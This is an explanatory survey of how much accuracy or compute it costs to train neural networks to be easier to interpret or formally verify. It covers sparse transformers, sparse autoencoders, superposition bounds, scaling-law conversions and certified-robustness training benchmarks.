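# The capability cost of training networks to be easier to verify or interpret

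## What does it mean to make a network easier to analyse, and how is the cost counted?

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose constants are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but they mostly don't know how the trained network arrives at its answers. To find out, researchers can train a network in the ordinary way and study it afterwards, which is called post-hoc analysis, or they can constrain the training so that the network is easier to study. The constraint usually makes the network less accurate or more expensive to build, and this is called its capability cost.

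### The parts of a network

The constants are the network's weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another, and it stays fixed once training ends. In an ordinary network, called a dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. A neuron adds up weighted activations from earlier units and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero.

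Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent.

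Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the final list is the sum of the starting list and every block's output. This additive structure makes transformers fairly well suited to close analysis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

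### Proving and understanding

"Easier to analyse" can mean two different things. One is that the network is easier to verify, which means proving mathematically that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verification programs, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, the network might classify handwritten digits, and the property might be that an image of a 7 is still classified as a 7 when every pixel may change by up to a small amount ε. A program can prove the property, produce an altered image that breaks it, or run out of time. Testing can't prove the property, because there are far too many altered images to try. The program has to bound all the outputs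 at once, for instance by working out the lowest and highest value that each activation could take. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. After seven rounds, Ladner and colleagues still describe verification as an open problem.

Interpretability aims to explain a network's computation in a way that a person can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. They then studied how one of these models closes a string, which must end with the same type of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. The mechanism they found has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active on any opening quote mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an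 attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

A proof does not provide this kind of explanation. The proof for the verified digit classifier only bounds its outputs for images close to that one 7, and the classifier could compute those outputs in any way.

Explaining how a network works also doesn't prove that it behaves correctly. Gao and colleagues also worked out that one of their models counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. From this they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat, and it did. Understanding the mechanism led them to a useful counterexample, but a verifier checking whether the model always closes nested lists correctly would have recorded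 that property as false.

### Features, circuits and faithfulness

The neuron that separates single from double quote marks is easy to read because it is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. Many neurons in ordinary language models are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for features instead, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept and affect the model's behaviour when someone changes them. A feature is often a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons.

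The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If superposition isn't the whole cause, a training method that removes it may still leave some units hard to read.

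A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as closing a quote. It is drawn as nodes (neurons, attention heads or features) and the connections between them.

In a dense model the common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train after the fact. It takes a list of activations *h*, rewrites it as a much longer list *z* in which only a few entries are nonzero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

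‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D*(*z*) is the rebuilt list. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises having many or large entries in *z*, and λ sets the balance. People then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, which is a cost of its own.

Because the SAE is a stand-in, its features may not reflect what the model does. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes the computation the model performs. Gao and colleagues test it by ablation. They freeze every node outside a circuit at its average activation and check that the model still does the task, then remove only the circuit and check that performance collapses. They consider this test imperfect. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a stricter one. For an SAE, they look for the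 smallest δ such that, for every activation in a region that covers synonyms of the words in a sentence, no entry of the rebuilt list differs from the original by more than δ.

They also measured how stable the labels are, across five families of language models. In the mildest attack, they replaced a single word with a synonym and compared the twenty most active features before and after. An overlap of 1 means the same features stayed on top. Averaged over layers, the overlap was at most 0.37 for an SAE on GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) and at most 0.78 for one on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of such swaps. Still, a readable label on one sentence guarantees little about a close paraphrase. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the GPT-2 SAE with verification in mind, the provable δ fell by about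 90%, yet only two or three of the top twenty features provably survived. Verification can therefore be applied to an interpretation, but it takes extra training and so far doesn't prove very much.

### Four ways to state the cost

For classifiers, researchers usually report how many percentage points of accuracy are lost. If ordinary training gives a standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test inputs classified correctly) of 95% and constrained training gives 80%, the loss in accuracy is 15 points. Points are easy to understand, but the same loss is a larger proportional increase in errors when accuracy starts high. A drop from 95% to 94% adds a fifth to the number of errors, while a drop from 50% to 49% adds a fiftieth.

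For language models, the natural measure of lost capability is extra prediction loss. An extra 0.05 nats means the model gives the right token about 5% less probability on a typical guess. Such figures are comparable only when they use the same test text and the same way of estimating loss. They also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after that stage but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A constrained network that matches a dense one on pretraining loss might therefore still fall behind it later.

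The compute multiplier is the most direct measure of the extra resources a constraint requires. It is how many times more training compute a constrained network needs to match an unconstrained one. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, both to train and to run, than unconstrained models of equal capability.

Finally, making a network easier to analyse can add parameters and slow throughput, which matters to whoever stores and runs it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add a module of human-named concepts to language models. With a fixed library of concepts, the module makes up about 89% of all parameters at the 10-million scale and about 4% in their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Having fewer nonzero parameters does not necessarily make a network faster. In the sparsest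 models of Gao and colleagues, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, but skipping the zeros saves little or no time because they are scattered, and graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers.

### Equal size, equal loss, equal compute

The capability cost of a method can appear very large, small or zero, depending on what the comparison holds fixed. In sparse transformers of equal size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. When a sparse and a dense model are compared at equal loss, the sparse model's circuits are about 16 times smaller, with no apparent capability cost. But this comparison leaves out the compute the sparse model needs to reach that loss, which is 100 to 1,000 times what the dense model needs.

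An equal-compute comparison measures which of the two networks predicts better when both are trained with the same amount of compute. Madsen and colleagues use this method. At each of several compute budgets, they train four to six model sizes, adjust the amount of training text to keep total compute nearly constant, and estimate the best loss available for that budget. To avoid worsening the loss, the concept module must help at least as much as the larger network or extra text that the same compute would have allowed. An equal-size comparison would not count slower training as a disadvantage. An equal-compute comparison leaves out the cost of running the network after training, which may be higher for years if the best network for the training budget is larger.

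Even "equal size" is ambiguous. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, both the loss and the circuits improved. That is an improvement at equal size only if size means the number of nonzero weights, because the wider model has more weights in total.

### Turning loss into compute

Extra loss and the compute multiplier describe the same shortfall, and a scaling law converts one into the other. Over a wide range, the best achievable loss *L* falls roughly as a power of training compute *C*. Madsen and colleagues fit an exponent of −0.060 for ordinary transformers that predict the next token:

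*L* = *a* · *C*^(−0.06)

Suppose a constrained network has a loss (1 + *x*) times that of a dense one with the same compute, and that both improve at this rate. To catch up, the constrained network needs *M* times the compute, where *M*^(−0.06) = 1/(1 + *x*). So

*M* = (1 + *x*)^(1/0.06) ≈ (1 + *x*)^16.7

Closing a 1% gap in loss then takes about 1.18 times the compute, a 5% gap about 2.25 times, and a 10% gap about 4.9 times. Even small gaps take much more compute to close because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. These multiples are also sensitive to the exponent. With −0.053, which Madsen and colleagues fit for a different type of language model, closing the 5% gap takes about 2.5 times the compute.

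The simple formula lets the loss fall to zero, but text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get there. A better description of the loss is a constant floor plus a part that shrinks with scale. Madsen and colleagues estimate the floor at 1.857 nats for the same ordinary transformers. For a network with a loss of 1.94, the simple formula predicts that 2.25 times the compute would bring the loss down to 1.848, which is below the floor and so unreachable with any amount of compute. Close to the floor, the formula greatly underestimates the compute needed to catch up.

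It is hard to say how close today's models are to the loss floor, because the floor itself is uncertain. The 90% interval around 1.857 runs from about 1.52 to 1.93, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the unknown floor among the problems Pachocki concedes with using loss as a measure. Still, leaving the floor out makes predictions noticeably worse. When Madsen and colleagues predicted the loss of Steerling-8B from much smaller models, a power law without a floor missed by 0.47 nats and a fit with a floor missed by 0.11. The multipliers above are best read as rough local estimates that apply to small gaps well above the floor.

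### Measuring the benefit

A loss of capability means little without a measure of how much easier the network became to analyse, and studies differ even more in how they measure this benefit than in how they measure the loss. Gao and colleagues use the number of connections in the smallest circuit that can do a task, averaged over 20 small Python tasks. They call this only a proxy, since a small circuit can still be unreadable. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a researcher-day each.

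Madsen and colleagues use four concept scores. One is the share of each prediction that passes through the concept module, which is 0.876 for Steerling-8B. That share includes concepts the model formed by itself as well as those people named, so a high score does not mean that the predictions relied on the named concepts. A language model gives another score, from 1 to 5, by judging whether each named concept points to fitting words.

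Certified accuracy, a measure used in verification, is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. It depends heavily on how large a perturbation the researchers allow.

Even within one project, the best training choice can depend on which of these measures is used. Training on more text improved the loss of the sparse transformers but generally made their circuits larger. In the concept models, larger networks were better at keeping named and unnamed concepts separate, while more text did more to improve the match between concepts and words, so no single way of dividing the training budget between network size and text was best on every measure. Across projects, there is no common scale for comparing a circuit with a sixteenth of the connections to a gain of ten points in certified accuracy.

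## Why might an analysable network be less capable?

A rule about a network's structure can only shrink the set of networks that training chooses from. Unconstrained training could also produce any network with mostly zero weights or one concept per neuron. So the best network under the rule can't fit the training data better than the best network without it. We can infer very little from this about the size of any loss of capability. A constrained network could even be more capable, because a good fit to training data doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data, and training rarely finds the best network. There are more specific arguments about where a large loss would come from.

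### Why overlapping features lowers the loss

The most developed argument starts from superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data to see when it appears. Each input *x* is a list of features. A feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to rebuild the original:

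*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and *b* is a list of learned offsets. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how rarely they are active. When all five are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

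A network with one dimension for two equally important features illustrates the reason. Each feature is active with probability *p*. If the network gives the dimension to one feature and guesses a constant for the other, the expected squared error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. It can instead store the features in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the ReLU recovers whichever one is active. This produces an error only when both are active at once, and the expected squared error is *p*²/3. If the features are always active, overlapping them gives four times the error of a dedicated dimension. Overlapping is better once *p* falls below 4/7, and at *p* = 1/100 its error is about a hundredth of the error with a dedicated dimension.

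Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. They could remove superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, from their toy networks by penalising large hidden activations, but the loss went up. They expect real networks with a fixed number of neurons to perform much worse without superposition, since it may in effect make a model much bigger than it looks. They also say it is very unclear how much of the toy results carries over.

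### Storing features and computing with them

A layer can store only as many overlapping features as later neurons can read back accurately. When a neuron reads one feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, every other active feature adds a small error. If *k* features are active, the errors could all have the same sign in the worst case, so each must be smaller than about 1/*k* of the total error allowed. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so *d* has to grow with *k*².

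Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to read each of *m* features with a weighted sum when at most *k* are active at once, and that no arrangement of directions does much better. Without the restriction to weighted sums, *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions suffice. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that about *k* log *m* dimensions are enough for weighted sums if they only have to succeed on a typical input, where errors of random sign mostly cancel. In all of these results, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

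Computing new features from old ones takes far more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that take a set of on/off inputs and compute *m*′ ANDs, each of which is on only when both inputs in a particular pair are on. They use a counting argument to find a lower bound on the number of neurons. A single architecture must be able to compute any such list of ANDs, given the right parameters. Even with the pairs fixed, the outputs can come in *m*′! different orders, and each order needs different parameters. The parameters therefore have to hold at least log₂(*m*′!) bits, which is roughly *m*′ log *m*′. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least about √(*m*′ log *m*′). The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network can get a fixed fraction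 of inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is under a half.

Adler and Shavit also show how to build a network that nearly reaches this limit, with about √*m*′ · log *m*′ neurons. In the simplest case, each AND gets its own random set of neurons. Each of its two inputs, when on, adds 1 to every neuron in the set, a fixed offset subtracts 1, and the ReLU removes anything negative, so the set stays active only if both inputs are on. The sets overlap a little, and the network removes the resulting noise by averaging over each set and cutting off small values.

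A network of *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. For 1,000 neurons that is around 100,000, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,000 for a network with one feature per neuron. The proofs cover on/off logic with very few inputs active at once, and the construction needs exponentially more neurons as the number of active inputs rises. Real features vary continuously and hundreds can be active together, so the 100,000 is not an estimate for a language model.

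### What one unit per feature would require

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had 33,554,432 features. About 65% never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million live features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

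If each live feature had its own unit, a layer would need about 12 million units, and a dense matrix connecting two such layers would have around 140 trillion weights, about 17,000 times as many parameters as the whole of Steerling-8B. If all 33.5 million features had their own units, the matrix would have over a quadrillion weights. With superposition, Vompa's formula implies that about 54,000 dimensions are enough to store all 33.5 million features in random directions and, with 300 active, read every one to within half of its maximum value 99% of the time.

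The feature count is also uncertain. It could be too high, because a larger SAE tends to split concepts more finely. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest. But the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all, and Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set. Even if the true number were a tenth of 12 million, the dense matrix would still have over a trillion weights.

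Elhage and colleagues themselves give a good reply to this argument. A network is limited mostly by how much arithmetic it can do, and the number of neurons matters only because standard designs do arithmetic for every neuron on every token. If 300 units are active in each of two layers, only 300 × 300 = 90,000 of those 140 trillion weights connect one active unit to another. A network that did only this arithmetic could have a separate unit for every feature, and Elhage and colleagues think superposition would probably not be the best design for it. Mixture-of-experts models do this partly. They group neurons into blocks and run each token through only a few, which gives the model more neurons for about the same amount of arithmetic. But the model has to choose which blocks to run before it has computed them, and the neurons have to switch on and off in groups.

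The bound on parameters supports this reply because it applies with or without superposition. A network with a separate neuron for each AND needs *m*′ neurons, but each neuron needs only two nonzero incoming weights, and specifying which two takes about log *m*′ bits. The total is again about *m*′ log *m*′. Superposition therefore makes the network much narrower without reducing the information it must hold, and a wide network takes a lot of compute mainly because current hardware is bad at skipping zeros. So far this extra compute has been hard to avoid. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) estimate that their wide, sparsely active design takes 8 to 14 times the training compute of a dense model at 1.3 billion parameters.

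### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Superposition is also one reason to expect robust networks to perform worse. When features are in superposition, reading one picks up a little of many others, so an adversary can corrupt the reading by changing all the others slightly. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Training the networks against attacks reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks 80% as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues infer that robust networks would have to represent fewer features, but they hesitate to apply this to real networks because adversarial attacks have other good explanations that don't involve superposition.

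Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can come from the data. In an example with round numbers, a label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one strong feature equals *y* 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features are each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and so has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

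Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06. This can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which gives their average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so robustness lowers standard accuracy by about five points.

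A better classifier can't avoid this. To beat 95% accuracy on unaltered inputs, it has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one, because a disagreement there nearly always means that the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, the same disagreement nearly always means that the adversary has shifted the weak features. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to treat them the same way. With these numbers, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs.

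The example depends on a small change turning an input into one that could easily have come from the other class. Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that common image datasets aren't like this, because images of different classes lie much further apart than the changes researchers usually allow. Suppose that any two natural images from different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. An image altered by at most ε per pixel is then within ε of its original and more than ε from every image of another class, so giving it the label of the nearest natural image is always right. This rule is both accurate and robust. On this view, robust networks lose accuracy because of how they are trained, and better training methods could recover it.

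This seems to me, as an argument about what is possible, to defeat any claim that image data make the trade-off inevitable.

It doesn't show how to find such a rule, though. Nobody has a list of all natural images, so a network has to learn a substitute from a finite sample.

A robust network may have to be large. Bubeck and Sellke showed in 2021 that, for a broad class of models, fitting noisy examples smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting them. Roughly *n* parameters can fit *n* examples, but a function that also changes slowly around each example needs about *n* times the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, smoothness would raise the requirement from 50,000 parameters to about 150 million. Real images vary in fewer ways than their pixels allow, so the true figure should be lower. Robustness may therefore require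 a larger network and more compute even where it need not reduce accuracy. Proving robustness can require still more, because there are proven limits on what interval bounds, the simplest proof method, can certify.

Tsipras and colleagues report that the features robust classifiers learn tend to fit human perception better, so a network that loses some capability through training for robustness may at least be easier to interpret.

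### The case that a simple model already exists

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) reject the idea of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They argue that there is no scientific evidence for one, and that interpretability often improves accuracy because developers can find and fix errors in the data. The opening argument about shrinking the set of networks does not include this benefit, because it holds the data fixed.

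Rudin and colleagues also make an argument that applies when the data is fixed, which goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. For many problems, a large number of quite different models, called the Rashomon set, have nearly the lowest possible error. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others showing that when this set is large, it is more likely to contain an interpretable model. A developer who picks that model gives up almost no accuracy. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula for predicting reoffending that can use more than 130 variables and appears to be no more accurate than a decision tree that uses a couple of them.

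A large Rashomon set is plausible here because the outcome is noisy and the data are structured. The noise means that even the best model makes many mistakes and that intricate patterns are hard to tell from chance. The data are structured in that each column of the table, such as age or number of past offences, is meaningful by itself.

Language is noisy too, which is why prediction loss has a floor. But noise produces ties mainly when data are scarce. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 70%, chance typically moves the result by about 1.4 points, which makes many models impossible to rank. Language models are tested on far more data. If the loss difference between two models varies by 1 nat from token to token, its average over 10 million tokens has an error of about 0.0003 nats (somewhat more in practice, because neighbouring tokens are related). Differences too small to detect in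 a medical dataset can therefore be measured here, and larger models keep getting lower losses than small, simple ones.

The condition on structure fails more clearly. Rudin and colleagues count text, images and sound as raw data, in which a single word or pixel isn't useful on its own, and they accept that neural networks have the advantage there. They maintain that interpretable neural networks can match ordinary ones on such data, but their examples come from computer vision, and they mean something weaker by "interpretable" in that setting, such as a visual explanation of intermediate steps. They also concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in extremely small models.

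The counting bound gives another reason to doubt that a language model could be simple as a whole. If 12 million features were computed from one another like the ANDs of Adler and Shavit, specifying them without errors would take about 260 million bits, however the network was organised, which is far too much for anyone to read like a decision tree. A large network could still be made of readable parts, and this weaker version of the Rashomon argument has some support. Mack and colleagues' sparsely active models matched the loss of dense models to within about 1%, so networks with similar loss and more readable features exist, but finding them took several times the compute. Rudin and colleagues themselves warn that finding an interpretable model can be computationally hard.

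### What theory predicts and what it leaves open

If the number of neurons is fixed, how much capability a network loses when superposition is removed should depend on its task. A network for a narrow task with a few frequently active features should lose little, while a general language model with millions of rare features should lose a lot. Making the network wider should recover much of the loss, but the extra compute required depends largely on how well the hardware handles sparse computation. Training for robustness should reduce accuracy more as the allowed perturbation grows, and most where small changes make one class look like another.

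None of these arguments gives a compute multiplier. The bounds hold only up to constant factors, so a multiplier of 2 fits them as well as one of 1,000. They also describe the best possible network, which ordinary training may not find.

Theory doesn't settle the effect of scale either. If larger models compute more features, the gap between *m*′ neurons and √(*m*′ log *m*′) widens, which suggests a growing penalty for giving every feature its own neuron. But Mack and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones also grows with scale, which would make wide, sparsely active networks relatively more efficient. Which effect is stronger depends on how many features real models compute and how efficiently hardware can skip the inactive ones, both of which must be measured.

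## How much accuracy does training for provable robustness cost?

Training for provable robustness lowers standard accuracy by anywhere from less than one percentage point on handwritten digits to about 35 points on small colour photographs when every pixel may change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. These figures come from certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. Nearly all the leading methods for ordinary ReLU networks compute that bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest technique available.

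### Pushing a box through the network

IBP represents all the allowed versions of an image as a box. If the original pixels are *x* and each may change by up to ε, the box has its centre at *x* and a radius of ε in every direction. A linear step with weights *W* and offsets *b* moves the centre *c* and changes the radius *r*:

*c*′ = *Wc* + *b*  and  *r*′ = |*W*|*r*

Here |*W*| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. IBP then applies the ReLU to the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which gives a new box for the next layer. IBP ends with a range for each class's score that contains the true score for every image in the original box.

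Training computes the loss on the worst case, in which the right class gets its lowest score and every wrong class gets its highest. Suppose the right class scores between 2 and 5 and the only wrong class between 1 and 3. The worst case is 2 against 3, so the classification isn't proved, and the loss is log(1 + *e*) = 1.31 nats. If training raises the lower end of the right class's range to 4, the worst case becomes 4 against 3, which proves the classification and reduces the loss to 0.31 nats.

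The calculation tracks two numbers per neuron instead of one, so it takes little compute, but training on it from the start is hard. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the first version needed hundreds of passes through the data, with ε growing slowly to its final value.

### Why interval bounds are loose

A network that computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for one input *x* between −1 and 1 outputs |*x*|, which lies between 0 and 1. IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1 and adds the bounds, which gives a range from 0 to 2. One ReLU reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and the other only at *x* = −1, but a box doesn't record which values can occur together. A verifier using these bounds couldn't prove that the output stays below 1.5, although it always does.

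Such errors compound. According to Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Training can lower a loose worst-case loss by making the network more robust, but also by changing the network so that its interval bounds are tighter. In the example, halving the weight on both ReLUs reduces the IBP range to between 0 and 1, but the network now computes |*x*|/2. Training could also shift an offset until one of the ReLUs never switches on. The other then has exact bounds, but the output can only rise or only fall as *x* increases. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that networks can compute any such one-directional, piecewise linear function of a single input with exact interval bounds. Training therefore favours simple functions over ones that depend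 on neurons cancelling each other out.

Mao and colleagues found signs of this in trained networks. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, the network trained with IBP had about a third as many neurons switching on or off within the box as one trained against attacks. They also estimated how close the interval bounds came to the best possible ones. For small perturbations, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, which suggests that forcing the bounds to be tight reduced the others' capability. The number of inactive neurons would be a poor measure of that loss, though, because two newer methods switched off more neurons than plain IBP on the same digits and still got better results.

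### The paradox of tighter bounds

An obvious remedy is a tighter bound. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each ReLU between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the input *v* to a ReLU lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, the upper line is *u*(*v* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). In the example, this gives (*x* + 1)/2 for one ReLU and (1 − *x*)/2 for the other. These add up to 1, so CROWN recovers the true range.

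Tighter bounds prove more about a given network. However, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained with five bounds and found that the loosest usually produced the best networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network trained with IBP had a certified accuracy of 86.8% when pixels could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. The same network trained with CROWN reached 70.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, IBP reached 29.0% and the next best bound reached 24.3%.

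The clearest case is a bound called hBox, which is provably tighter than interval bound propagation (IBP), so it certifies every example that IBP certifies. The best weights for IBP must therefore be at least as good under hBox, and with a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could never give lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. In the experiments, hBox training did give lower certified accuracy, at 83.7% on the MNIST network, so the optimisation must be at fault.

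Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. The first is that it is discontinuous under some bounds. CROWN, for example, uses one of two lines as the lower bound for each ReLU, depending on whether the input range extends further below zero or above it. Suppose the range is from −1 + *w* to 1 + *w*, where *w* is a weight. The lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0 when *w* is just below zero, but almost −1 when *w* is just above zero. A tiny change in *w* can therefore move the bound by about 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

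The other property is that the loss can be a very complicated function of the weights, on which gradient descent can easily get stuck. As the first layer's weights move in a straight line, IBP's output bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree of these polynomials. Jovanović and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two properties, and none of their modified bounds beat IBP, because improving one property usually worsened another.

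CROWN-IBP compromises between IBP and CROWN by using interval bounds for all the intermediate layers and CROWN's linear bounds only for the final output. It can move gradually to pure interval bounds during training. It often does better than plain IBP, but not reliably.

### Replacing part of the bound with an attack

The more successful approach has been to keep the loose intervals but rely on them less. Adversarial training searches the box for an image with high loss, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the box if it leaves. The loss at the image it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while IBP gives an upper bound. Three recent methods aim for a value between the two.

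SABR first runs an attack and then applies IBP to a much smaller box around the image the attack found. TAPS divides the network in two, with IBP for the early layers and an attack for the later ones, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

None of these losses is a valid bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. After training, a slower verifier tries to prove robustness using branch and bound. Where its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Splitting the earlier example at *x* = 0 makes even plain intervals exact, because only one ReLU is active in each half. The trained network must be simple enough for this search to finish, which is a weaker requirement than having tight intervals.

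### What CTBench measured

Until recently, researchers compared these methods using published figures that came from different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues put the methods into one library, CTBench, and used the same seven-layer convolutional network and the same verifier for each, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. They also tuned each method's settings and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training.

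The table gives their results in per cent. TinyImageNet is a harder set of small photographs with 200 classes. The last column shows the method with the highest certified accuracy.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Ordinary training: standard | Adversarial training (PGD): standard | IBP: standard / certified | Best method: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.16 / 98.52 (TAPS) |
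| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.56 / 93.95 (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 (MTL-IBP) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 (MTL-IBP) |

The best certified method has lower standard accuracy than ordinary training, by 0.3 and 0.9 points on MNIST, 12.5 and 37.0 points on CIFAR-10, and 12.0 points on TinyImageNet. The 12.0-point loss on TinyImageNet is proportionally larger than the 12.5-point loss on CIFAR-10, because it is a quarter of the ordinary network's accuracy.

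Most of the accuracy loss on photographs comes from making robustness provable, rather than from making the network robust. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 2.6 points, and the best certified network is another 9.9 points lower. At 8/255, the corresponding drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points.

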